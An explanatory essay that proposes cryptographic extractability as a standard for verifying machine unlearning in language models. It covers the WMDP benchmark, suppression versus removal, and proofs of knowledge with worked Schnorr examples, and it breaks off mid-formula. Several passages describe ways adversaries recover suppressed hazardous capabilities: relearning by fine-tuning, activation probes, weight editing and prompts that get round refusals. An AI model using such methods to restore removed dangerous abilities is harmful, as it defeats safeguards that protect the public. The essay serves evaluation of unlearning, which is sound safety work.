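# Cryptographic extractability as a standard for verifying machine unlearning

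## What it means to claim that a model has lost a capability

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that chosen data, knowledge or abilities no longer affect what it can do. Developers use it when a model has learned something it should not have, such as a private person's address or a way to make a virus more transmissible. After applying an unlearning method, a developer would like to tell regulators and the public that the hazardous ability is gone, but this is hard to check because a model may have an ability it does not show. Cryptography defines exactly what it means for a machine to know something. The machine knows it if an efficient procedure with access to the machine, called an extractor, can produce it. Applied to unlearning, this definition suggests a standard under which an ability counts as removed only if recovering it from the model takes about as much effort as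 teaching it to a model that never had it. The parts of this standard come from separate fields: cryptography supplies the extractor, and unlearning research supplies the comparison with a model that never had the ability.

### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into short units called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that define the function. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 501.3 billion parameters for one recent model, Beam. As the model processes text, each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every token, while the weights stay the same across prompts.

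Training sets a model's weights. An algorithm runs the model on a stretch of text, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens during pretraining, the first and longest phase. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on much less material. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or refuse certain requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it for their own purposes.

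*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), describes knowledge as spread over many weights that also store other knowledge, so a change meant to erase one item can damage unrelated ones. A model therefore has no equivalent of a database row that can be deleted to remove a fact.

Unlearning methods work from examples. The developer assembles a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material on which it should keep performing. The method then changes the weights to lower performance on the forget set while maintaining it on the retain set. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the simplest case, in which the forget set is a known part of the training data and the ideal result behaves like a model retrained without it.

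Hazardous knowledge can rarely be separated so neatly. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to remove dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from existing models. For biology, their forget set was a collection of research papers, including those their test questions were based on. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub by keyword and had a language model rate the passages, so the keywords and the rating prompt largely determined what the model was supposed to lose. They used general encyclopedia text as the retain set because their method worked better when the two sets had little in common.

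### Two aims under one name

The older aim of unlearning is to delete the influence of particular records. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace the field to the question of whether a company could honour such a request without discarding a model also trained on thousands of other people's data. Copyright holders may want the same thing for their works. In both cases the target is a list of records, and retraining the model without them meets the demand by construction, but this is often too expensive for a large model.

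The newer aim is to remove hazardous knowledge or ability in fields such as biology, chemistry and computer security, but there is no list of what to remove. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, yet removing all of it would be absurdly broad. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add that a model may rebuild a lost synthesis route by recombining the harmless chemistry it kept. For this reason, they regard privacy as the most workable use of unlearning.

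Removing the influence of training data does not guarantee removing a capability, or the reverse. Bogen and colleagues show that CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. The studio's images were left out, but the licensed pictures include people's own photographs of the character. For the reverse case, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer training a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission. If the developer later has to unlearn them, making the model fail on those particular problems is not enough. The model should also lose any general mathematical skill it gained from the solutions, to the extent that a model trained without them would lack it.

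Yoon and colleagues conclude that "machine unlearning" should refer only to deleting specified data, and that work on hazardous knowledge should use another name, such as "suppression". The wider usage is probably too settled to change. Their more useful demand is that anyone claiming unlearning specify a reference model, which represents what would have happened without the unwanted training. Claims about removing hazardous abilities need this baseline as much as claims about deleting records do.

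Liu makes the same distinction, between revoking access to data and correcting a model, and suggests that weaker guarantees are enough for correction, since developers are willing to release models that seem safe enough. Weaker guarantees are reasonable for correcting outdated facts or a rude tone, but less reasonable when the capability could help someone build a weapon and people will deliberately try to recover it.

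### What the WMDP benchmark measures

Most claims to have unlearned hazardous knowledge rest at least partly on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions published by Li and colleagues. It has 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Evaluators usually count the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so random guessing earns 25%.

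The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues instead asked about knowledge that is a precursor to, a neighbour of or a component of the dangerous kind. To check the proxy, they used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. A model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more sensitive knowledge of the same sort, although both sets measure that knowledge only through exam answers.

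According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, scored 82.2% in biology. This suggests that it knew much of the material, but doesn't show whether it could have used that knowledge.

For unlearning, the low scores matter. Li and colleagues applied their method, RMU, which disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text, to a small open model called Zephyr-7B. Its biology score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But on MMLU's virology questions, which are close to the target material, its score dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a Center for AI Safety web page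 announcing an earlier version of the work, makes the strongest form of the claim, that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

A fall towards 25% means that, under that prompt and scoring method, the model's choice of letter carries almost no information about the right answer, and a casual user will probably get little help from it. The score doesn't show whether the facts are gone or are still in the weights but blocked from reaching the output by something later in the computation. Li and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that because RMU had changed only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In an appendix, they applied RMU to a related model, fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, and saw its score on the cybersecurity questions recover. But the forget set contains the relevant material, so part of the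 recovery could be fresh learning. Only a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge would distinguish fresh learning from knowledge that was still in the weights.

A score of 25%, the score expected from random guessing, can reflect more than a lack of biology knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that three language models could pick the right option on 405 of the 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question. A model that matched them on those and guessed at random on the other 868 would score about 49%. If an edit pushes a model far below that level, it may have disrupted how the model handles text in general, including the ordinary test-taking skill that lets it spot a likely answer.

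Guessing can also make an attack on an unlearned model look more successful than it was. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), a paper on a different unlearning method, examines which cybersecurity answers an unlearned model recovered after an attack. It reports that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, compared with 14% of the remaining 7. One of the most easily recovered answers is that the "max_len" setting in a software-testing tool sets a maximum length, which can be guessed from the name. The sample is tiny, but some of what looks like recovered knowledge may be a restored ability to guess.

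### Suppression and removal

Li and colleagues also supply harmless practice targets, one of which is physics. Suppose a developer edits a model until it answers physics questions at chance but does as well as before in law and history. A tester then fine-tunes it for a few minutes on fifty solved problems about falling bodies. If the model can now answer questions about lenses and electric circuits, which the fifty problems didn't cover, it still had its knowledge of physics after the edit. The developer had suppressed the capability, meaning that the model stopped showing it but a little training brought it back. The developer had removed the capability if the tester instead has to train the model on physics textbooks, and this takes about as much work as teaching physics to a comparable model that had never been trained on it.

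Defined this way, suppression and removal are the two ends of a scale that measures how much effort relearning takes. An edit that makes relearning take a third as much effort as first learning falls between them, and is best reported as that figure. Other authors draw the distinction differently. Shankar and colleagues have three levels: behavioural suppression, in which the model merely stops producing the content; attenuation, in which the internal traces are weaker but still present; and true forgetting, in which the model is equivalent to one trained without the forget set. None of the methods they reviewed reaches true forgetting. *SoK* (2025), another survey, sorts methods by what their designers intend, and treats suppression as the more practical goal because complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. Intention is a poor guide to the result, however, since a method designed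 for erasure may achieve only suppression. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) bases the distinction on what happens inside the model, and argues that an edit can disable the final step that turns activations into words while the activations still encode the answer. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, to mean taking records out of the training data.

### Levels of access

How much the difference matters depends on what an adversary can access. Shankar and colleagues use the standard security terms. A black-box adversary can only send prompts and read outputs, a gray-box adversary also knows something about the model's design or how its developer edited it, and a white-box adversary has full access to the model. For unlearning, it helps to divide access by what the adversary can see and change, because each added level gives the adversary a new way to look for the missing capability.

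| Access | What the adversary has | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The text of the model's replies | Rewording, translation, and prompts designed to get round a refusal |
| Full outputs | The probability of each possible next token | A view of answers the model ranks highly but does not write |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers for any input | Probes, small classifiers trained to read information from those numbers |
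| Weights | The complete model | Fine-tuning and direct editing, with no one watching |

Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the weights. Li and colleagues had this arrangement in mind when they excluded later fine-tuning from the threats their method was meant to withstand, because the company can run the unlearning method again after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the result. This reasoning holds up fairly well for a model that stays on its owner's servers. The owner can filter requests and replies, watch for abuse, and repair a weakness once someone finds it, so suppression may be enough.

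Open release removes those defences. Once the weights are public, anyone can modify them in any way, and O'Brien and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the copies. Bogen and colleagues note that bare weights cannot carry filters, so any filtering is up to whoever runs the model. An adversary can privately try many recovery methods, including ones invented after release. Anyone willing to make a small effort can then recover a suppressed capability, whereas a removed one is no easier to obtain from this model than from one that never had it.

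When a developer releases a model's weights and says that a capability is gone, it is making a claim about every procedure that anyone might later run on those weights. It bases that claim on the few procedures its own testers have tried. A standard for verifying unlearning has to specify what evidence would justify saying that the capability was removed.

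## How cryptography defines knowledge and ability

Cryptographers have needed a test of what a machine knows since the 1980s, because their protocols rely on secrets that the owner will not show. Tompa gives an example in *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge*. An associate hands you a 500-digit number and claims to know its prime factors. You could check the factors quickly if you saw them, but the associate wants to convince you without revealing anything useful. You can instead ask questions that only someone able to produce the factors could keep answering correctly. It took cryptographers several attempts between 1985 and 1992 to define exactly what "able to produce" means.

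### The first definitions

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the setting that the later work shares. One machine, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, by answering its questions. In this setting, a message conveys knowledge only if the receiver could not feasibly have computed it alone. A thousand random bits are therefore information but not knowledge, since the receiver could have generated random bits itself. "Feasibly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

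Near the end of the paper, Goldwasser and colleagues propose that a machine knows the factors of a number if another efficient machine can use it to compute them. The second machine may run the first more than once and alter its memory between runs. Their example is a machine that picks two primes at random, multiplies them, erases the primes and prints the product. One could say that this machine knew the factors because they were once in its memory, or because an observer watching its computation could have worked them out. Both criteria are too narrow, because a machine may be capable of computing the factors even if its program never does so.

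A machine can know something it never prints. Suppose, for example, that a prover can find square roots modulo 77, meaning that when given a remainder, it returns a number whose square leaves that remainder on division by 77. An extractor picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 are square roots of 23 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the prover cannot tell which one the extractor started from. If it returns 45, the extractor subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. An answer of 32 reveals the factor 11 in the same way. Answers of 10 and 67 don't reveal a factor, so the extractor tries again with a new number. Each try has an even chance of success.

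*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (Feige, Fiat and Shamir, 1988) uses square roots modulo a composite number to explain when a verifier should be convinced that a prover knows the number's factors. A verifier that asks for the roots of random numbers cannot use the answers to factor the modulus, because it has no roots of its own to compare them with. If the verifier instead produced those numbers by squaring ones it chose, it could factor the modulus by comparing the answers with the roots it already has. The prover cannot tell which kind of verifier it is answering, so its answers to the ordinary verifier are good evidence that it knows the factors.

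Earlier interactive proofs established that a statement was true, such as that a problem has a solution. Such a proof cannot show that a prover knows a number's prime factors, because every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation whether or not the prover can find it. Feige and colleagues considered saying that a prover knows a secret if some efficient machine with complete control over the prover could print it. This definition is very broad, since it includes secrets that sit in code the prover never uses or that emerge only from combining many runs, and the prover "may not even be 'aware'" of them. But as a condition on proofs it was close to circular, because nothing connected the knowledge to what the verifier could observe.

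They solved this by requiring a single extractor that works on every prover able to convince the verifier often enough. The extractor receives the prover's program, stored information and random choices, and must output the secret with probability close to 1. Tompa and Woll (1987), in *Random Self-Reducibility and Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Possession of Information*, proposed a definition based on the same concept, with some technical differences. They set a limit ε, some number below 1, on the probability that the verifier accepts but the extractor fails.

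### What Bellare and Goldreich repaired

Both definitions said too little about provers that succeed only rarely. If Tompa and Woll's ε is 1/4, a prover that convinces the verifier one time in eight meets their condition even if the extractor never gets anything from it. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, found a less obvious gap in the definition of Feige and colleagues, which covers only provers with a "non-negligible" chance of success. A probability is non-negligible if, for some fixed c, it stays above 1/n^c once the input length n is large enough, and negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every c. Researchers had treated these as the only two possibilities and ignored the negligible case as too rare to matter.

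A probability can be neither negligible nor noticeable. Bellare and Goldreich describe a prover that succeeds on a logical formula of length n with probability 1/n^k, where k depends on the formula and every value of k keeps recurring as formulas get longer. For formulas of length 100, that is 1% when k is 1, one in 10,000 when k is 2 and one in a million when k is 3. No fixed power of n bounds the probability from below, so it is not noticeable, and the earlier definition guarantees nothing about this prover. But it is not negligible either, because it keeps returning to 1/n as formulas get longer, so it can't be ignored.

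The gap mattered when a proof of knowledge was one step in a larger protocol. Suppose Alice will send Bob a secret only after he convinces her that he already has it. A proof that Alice gives nothing away has to show that Bob could have produced the secret himself, and it uses the extractor to do so. If the extractor is only guaranteed to work on provers that succeed often, the argument fails when Bob rarely succeeds but happens to succeed this time. According to Bellare and Goldreich, cryptographers had relied on this reasoning for an encryption scheme in which a device decrypts a message only for someone who has shown they already know its contents. The scheme was secure, but its security had been "hand-waved" rather than proved.

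Bellare and Goldreich removed the cutoff. Their extractor always succeeds eventually, but it may take longer on provers that convince the verifier less often. They credit an earlier definition by Feige and Shamir with fixing the main flaw, and say that researchers had overlooked how much that definition differed from its predecessor.

### The definition in full

The definition starts from a relation R, a set of pairs (x, y). The first member, x, is a public input that both machines see, such as a 500-digit number. The second, y, is a witness for x, such as the list of its factors. The verifier V is a fixed, efficient machine that makes random choices, while the prover P can be anything at all. Write p(x) for the probability that V accepts after interacting with P on input x, and κ(x) for the knowledge error, a number from 0 to 1. In Bellare and Goldreich's Definition 3.1, V is a knowledge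 verifier for R with knowledge error κ if it meets two conditions:

- **Non-triviality.** There is a prover that makes V accept every time, on every x that has a witness.
- **Validity.** There are a constant c > 0 and a machine K such that the following holds for every prover P and every x that has a witness. If p(x) > κ(x), then K, given x and the ability to run P, outputs a witness for x within an expected number of steps of at most

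|x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x)),

where |x| is the length of x.

K is called the universal knowledge extractor because the same K must work for every prover and every input. Each call to the prover counts as one step, however long the prover takes to reply, so the bound measures the extractor's own computation. The knowledge error is roughly the probability that the verifier accepts a prover with no witness, for instance because the prover guessed correctly.

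Take an input of length 100, with c = 2 and κ = 1/2. The numerator is then 10,000, and the bound depends on how far the prover's success rate exceeds one half:

| Probability of acceptance, p | p − κ | Bound on expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 40,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.501 | 0.001 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.5 or less | zero or negative | No guarantee |

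Bellare and Goldreich also prove that this definition is equivalent to one in which the extractor runs in expected polynomial time and its chance of success varies. This extractor outputs a witness with probability at least p − κ and otherwise reports failure. With p = 0.51 in the example above, it would succeed with probability at least 0.01.

The last row of the table shows a limit of the definition. A prover that has the witness but refuses to answer has p = 0, and the definition implies nothing about it. So although convincing the verifier more often than κ is evidence of knowledge, a prover that fails to do so may still have the witness.

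Feige and colleagues considered only efficient provers, arguing that an infinitely powerful one knows everything about its inputs by definition. Bellare and Goldreich reject this restriction. They hold that a prover has shown that it knows whatever an efficient machine can compute with its help, a definition that makes sense however much computing power the prover has.

The word "expected" in the bound refers to an average over the extractor's random choices. Goldreich (1998), in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, objects that an average can hide very long individual runs. For example, a machine that takes 2^n steps with probability 1/2^n, and very few otherwise, has a small expected running time. Goldreich therefore defined "strong" proofs of knowledge, whose extractor must finish within a strict polynomial limit. However, some proofs of knowledge are not known to meet this stricter definition.

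### Rewinding, worked through in Schnorr's protocol

Schnorr's identification scheme, from *Efficient Identification and Signatures for Smart Cards*, is simple enough to run by hand. It works modulo a prime number, here 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 matters. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. This cycle has 11 members, so exponents matter only modulo 11.

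The prover's secret is the exponent 7. Its public value is 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13. With numbers this small anyone can read the secret off the list of powers, but real systems use numbers so large that their designers assume nobody can recover the exponent. The prover has to show that it knows the exponent behind 13 without giving it away. As the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Schnorr's Protocol* sets out, the two machines exchange three messages:

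1. The prover picks a fresh random number r, here 5, and sends the commitment 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, here 3.
3. The prover sends the response r + challenge × secret. This is 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 4 modulo 11.

The verifier checks that 2 raised to the response equals the commitment times the public value raised to the challenge, modulo 23. The left side is 2^4 = 16. On the right, 13^3 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23, and 9 × 12 = 108 leaves 16, so the verifier accepts.

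An extractor runs the same prover but saves its state just after it has sent the commitment 9. Having received the response 4 to the challenge 3, it restores the saved state and sends the challenge 8 instead. The prover still has r = 5, so it responds with 5 + 8 × 7 = 61, which leaves 6. This response also passes the check, since both sides leave 18. The extractor now has two equations with the same unknown r:

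r + 3 × secret = 4 and r + 8 × secret = 6 (modulo 11).

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 5 × secret = 2 modulo 11. The only solution modulo 11 is 7, because 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11.

Restoring a saved state and asking something else is called rewinding. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power* (Yung, 1990) explains why successful rewinding shows that the prover has knowledge. In a real conversation the verifier could have sent any of the possible challenges, so a reliable prover must be ready to answer all of them. Rewinding only collects more than one of those answers. The extractor is also efficient, so the prover could run it on itself and obtain the witness.

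The verifier can't do this, because it gets only one response for each commitment. In a run it sees the triple 9, 3, 4, which anyone could have produced without the secret. They could choose the challenge 3 and the response 4 first, then find a commitment that passes the check. The commitment must give 2^4 = 16 when multiplied by 13^3 = 12, so it is 9. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines zero-knowledge proofs along these lines. A proof is zero-knowledge if an efficient machine, without the prover's help, could generate something the verifier cannot tell apart from what it sees in a real run.

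A dishonest verifier might choose its challenge based on the commitment, so the simulator, the machine that produces the imitation, can't know the challenge in advance. It guesses a challenge and prepares a commitment for it. If the verifier sends a different challenge, the simulator resets the verifier and tries again. With 11 possible challenges, this takes about 11 attempts, but with a realistically large set it would take far too long. For Schnorr's protocol, the simple argument therefore covers only verifiers that choose their challenges at random.

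Feige and colleagues point out that resetting the prover shows that it knows the secret, while resetting the verifier shows that it learns nothing. A proof can have both properties because the extractor can reset the prover and the verifier cannot. If the prover carelessly reused r = 5 in a second run and received a different challenge, the verifier would have the same two equations as the extractor and could solve them for the secret.

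### Knowledge error and repetition

A prover that does not know Schnorr's secret can still prepare for one challenge, as the simulator does, and pass by luck one time in 11. Bellare and Goldreich introduced the knowledge error to account for such luck. They illustrate it with a protocol about graphs from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other.

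The public input is a pair of isomorphic graphs, G1 and G2, and the witness is the relabelling that turns G1 into G2. The prover randomly relabels G1 to make a third graph, H, and sends it to the verifier. The verifier picks 1 or 2 at random, and the prover must show how to relabel that graph to get H. A prover that knows the witness can always do this. Without the witness, a prover can guess which graph the verifier will pick and make H from that one. The guess will be right half the time, so the knowledge error is 1/2.

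This protocol also shows why the extractor's time depends on p − κ. Suppose a prover makes its random choices before each run and is accepted 60% of the time. If it could never answer both queries for the same H, the verifier would accept at most 50% of the time. It must therefore be able to answer both for at least a fifth of the graphs it sends, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The two answers connect G1 to H and H to G2, so together they give the witness. An extractor that rewinds once for each H therefore needs at most five attempts on average. That limit rises to 50 attempts if the prover is accepted 51% of the time, and to 500 at 50.1%.

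Earlier definitions counted only a long series of rounds of this protocol as a proof of knowledge. Under Definition 3.1, a single round also counts, and repetition strengthens the proof. Bellare and Goldreich show that running a protocol m times in sequence, and accepting only if every run succeeds, reduces the knowledge error from κ to essentially κ^m. Ten rounds of the graph protocol reduce the error to about one in a thousand, and twenty reduce it to about one in a million.

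Their proof has to handle provers that adapt, which can behave differently in round 12 because of what happened in round 11. Suppose a prover passes all twenty rounds one time in a thousand. Its overall success rate is the product of its success rates in each round, given that it passed the earlier ones. At least one of these rates must be at least 0.7, because twenty factors below that would multiply to less than a thousandth. In that round the prover does much better than one half, so the extractor for a single round can work there. It replays the earlier rounds to reach that point and then starts rewinding. The proof is harder when the verifier sends all its queries at once, because the extractor can no longer hold the other rounds fixed while it works on one. Bellare and Goldreich proved that case only for a special class of verifiers, though the class included every verifier then known.

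The knowledge error κ can also be ignored when it is far below the probability at which the extractor's time limit allows a brute-force search for the witness, because the extractor can then run that search alongside its other work. Bellare and Goldreich set κ to zero in this case, and the time bound becomes |x|^c / p(x).

### From knowing a string to performing a task

A witness is a single string, but people often want to know what a machine can do. Yung imagines that the US National Security Agency announces a fast method for factoring large numbers and refuses to publish it. Other cryptographers would want evidence, and one set of factors would not be enough. The agency might also have only a sealed device that takes in numbers and outputs their factors, in which case it could not prove that it knows the algorithm. Yung proposes a statistical test in which the verifier sends many random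 numbers and the prover shows that it can factor them. The corresponding extractor must use the prover to factor fresh numbers that it cannot factor itself.

Yung's definition assumed that the task was too hard for ordinary efficient machines. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *Proving Computational Ability*, drop this assumption and carry over the repairs they had made to the definition of knowledge. The public input x now identifies a task instead of a single puzzle. Each x has a relation R_x, the set of pairs (z, y) in which y is a correct solution to the instance z, and a probability distribution D_x from which the instances come. For factoring, x might set the length of the numbers, z would be a number of that length, and y would be its factors.

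The verifier and prover interact as before, and the non-triviality condition is essentially the same. If the prover convinces the verifier with probability p(x) > κ(x), an ability extractor must be able to solve the task with the prover's help. The extractor receives x, along with the record of one conversation that convinced the verifier and a supply of independent instances drawn from D_x. It must output a correct solution to any one of them within an expected |x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x)) steps, the same bound as for knowledge.

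Bellare and Goldreich also define a strong ability extractor, which must solve the single instance it is given. A prover that always solves one instance in a thousand, and never the rest, has an ability only in the weaker sense. The weaker extractor can try instances until it reaches one the prover can solve, but the strong extractor is usually given an instance the prover can't help with.

Knowledge is a special case of ability. Suppose the distribution D_x always produces the instance x, and the solutions to x are its witnesses. Solving the task then means producing a witness for x, so the definition of ability becomes the earlier definition of knowledge.

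With a wider distribution, the result depends on which instances are likely. A machine that can factor only numbers with a small prime factor will seem able to factor if most test numbers have one, but not if none do. Bellare and Goldreich accept that some dependence on the distribution "seems inevitable". They also define a distribution-free version, in which the same verifier and extractor work for every distribution they can sample. This spares the designer from building a new test for each distribution, but a prover that passes has still shown its ability only on the distribution used.

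### Extracting the ability to invert a function

Bellare and Goldreich's main example uses a one-way permutation, a function that rearranges the n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The verifier picks a random string v and accepts if the prover returns the string that the function maps to v. The verifier checks the answer by applying the function once. Bellare and Goldreich prove that this one-question test is a proof of ability with knowledge error zero.

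The extractor has no information about how the prover's successes are distributed. A success rate of 1% could come from a prover that always inverts 1% of strings, or from one that inverts any string but only on 1% of attempts. The extractor should try many strings a few times each against the first prover, and a few strings many times each against the second. So it runs several searches side by side, each suited to a different possibility. If p is 1/128, one search takes 64 strings and makes 2 attempts at each, the next takes 32 strings and makes 4 attempts at each, and so on up to a single string with 128 attempts. The actual numbers are larger by a factor that is polynomial in n, to make failure very unlikely. Every search takes about the same time, and at least one suits the way the prover's successes are distributed. The total running time is a polynomial in n divided by p, as the definition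 requires.

For the strong version, the verifier sends 2n random strings at once and accepts only if the prover inverts all of them. The extractor also receives 2n strings and has to invert at least one. Bellare and Goldreich show that if a prover has an appreciable chance of inverting all 2n, there is a position in the list at which it has a usable chance of inverting each of at least half of all possible strings. The extractor puts each of its strings in that position in turn, fills the rest of the list with random strings, and queries the prover repeatedly. It fails only if none of its strings is among those the prover has a usable chance of inverting. When n is 10, the extractor has 20 strings, and the chance of this is at most about one in a million.

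In both versions, the test strings are new to the prover and the extractor's strings come from the same distribution as the verifier's, so a few correct answers can support a claim about a general ability. A prover with a memorised list of solutions would succeed only when a random string happened to be on the list.

### Extractors that depend on the prover's code

All the extractors so far use the prover as a black box. They send it messages and read its replies without looking at how it works. Unlike a black-box adversary, they can also rewind it to an earlier state. Feige and colleagues did give their extractor the prover's program, but saw little point in analysing it, because a single extractor has to work on every possible prover, including one whose author has scrambled the code. Resetting and rerunning the program was enough for their purposes.

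Bellare and Goldreich went further and withheld the prover's private input and random choices from the extractor. They wanted to define the knowledge that a prover demonstrates in a conversation, rather than everything it might have stored. The restriction suits that purpose, but someone checking whether a machine contains a secret has reason to give the extractor access to the machine's internals.

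Black-box extraction is difficult for succinct proofs, which are short certificates that a long computation was done correctly. Such a proof can be far shorter than the witness behind it, and in non-interactive systems the prover sends only one message, so rewinding may not produce a second response. Cryptographers often use a white-box definition for these proofs. For every efficient prover, there must be an efficient extractor that receives the same inputs and random choices and outputs a witness whenever the prover produces an acceptable proof, except with negligible probability. The extractor may be designed around that prover's code. The designers of many of these systems assume that such an extractor exists without showing how to build it.

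Access to the code may allow some extraction that rewinding alone cannot achieve. In a later addition to the paper on strong proofs of knowledge, Goldreich reports Barak and Lindell's result that, for certain constant-round zero-knowledge protocols, no black-box extractor can run in strict polynomial time. This result does not rule out an extractor that uses the code, but Barak, Lindell and Vadhan later ruled that out too, assuming that sufficiently strong one-way permutations exist.

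Letting the extractor depend on the prover also creates a loophole. In the Schnorr example, a program that only prints 7 is a perfect extractor for any prover whose public value is 13, including a prover that knows nothing. Definition 3.1 rules this out by requiring one extractor to handle every public value. Bellare and Goldreich considered allowing a separate extractor for each prover and concluded that this would make little sense in practice, since a prover may come with private information. An extractor made for that prover could have the same information built in. The white-box definition avoids the problem only if the prover and its extractor are fixed before the instance on which the extractor must succeed is drawn.

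## Two rival definitions: no information left, and no difference from retraining

Unlearning researchers rarely define removal in terms of extractors. Some require that the weights hold no information about the target, and others that the unlearned model be no different from one trained without the forget set. For the same model, either definition can yield a different result from extractability, the standard that compares the cost of recovering a capability with the cost of teaching it to a model that never had it.

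### No information about the answer

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal one question at a time. Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948, the right answer, or 1949. They compare the real world with one in which the WHO dates from 1949 and the developer trained and unlearned the model in the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two worlds, although randomness in training may still make them differ.

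Mutual information turns this into an equation. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write Y for the answer, treated as random, θ for the weights after training and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The method U removes the fact completely if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

Someone who thinks the two years equally likely starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the weights reveal the answer, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they allow a guess that is right 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits. If it is zero, nobody who has only the weights can guess better than a coin toss, however much computing power they use.

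Requiring that no information be left is stricter than making the model give wrong answers. Suppose an edit makes a model always choose the wrong one of two years. Anyone who knows about the edit can pick the other year, so the weights still contain the full bit of information even though the model never answers correctly.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a real model, because the world in which the WHO dates from 1949 doesn't exist. Deeb and Roger estimate it by attacking the model and measuring how many held-out facts they recover, meaning facts that the attack was never given. High accuracy shows the information was there, but accuracy near chance shows only that it is probably absent. They also restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model with any general knowledge has some information about the WHO's date, since general knowledge rules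 out a million-year-old WHO.

The equation also covers only the weights. Suppose a model stores only whether the answer matches a random bit kept in another file. The weights alone then reveal nothing about the year, but someone who also finds the file can work it out. If attackers may use other material, an auditor has to measure how much the weights add to what that material already reveals.

### An answer that is present but out of reach

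Encryption shows how information can remain in a model without being extractable. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. Suppose a developer encrypts "1948", destroys the private key, and leaves the ciphertext in the weights as the only trace of the answer. The encryption must include fresh randomness, or an attacker could encrypt both candidate years and see which result matches the ciphertext.

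The ciphertext still determines the answer, and an attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying every possible private key. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, and by Deeb and Roger's definition the fact is still there. But if the encryption is secure, no efficient extractor can do noticeably better than guessing, so the fact is not extractable.

Zero information is the better goal for an arbitrary secret that must be kept indefinitely, such as a password. Someone may have copied the private key or may later break the encryption, and nobody can recall released weights. Extractability is better suited to hazardous capabilities, where the practical concern is what an attacker with realistic resources can do. Zero information would be too strict for these, because a model that knows ordinary chemistry has some information about dangerous chemistry.

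### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure between these two positions. They give the example of intercepted messages that have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Their measure limits the observer to a chosen set of prediction rules, called a predictive family V, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain size. Each rule f takes side information x and assigns a probability to every possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains under the best rule in the family is

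H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f\[x\](y)],

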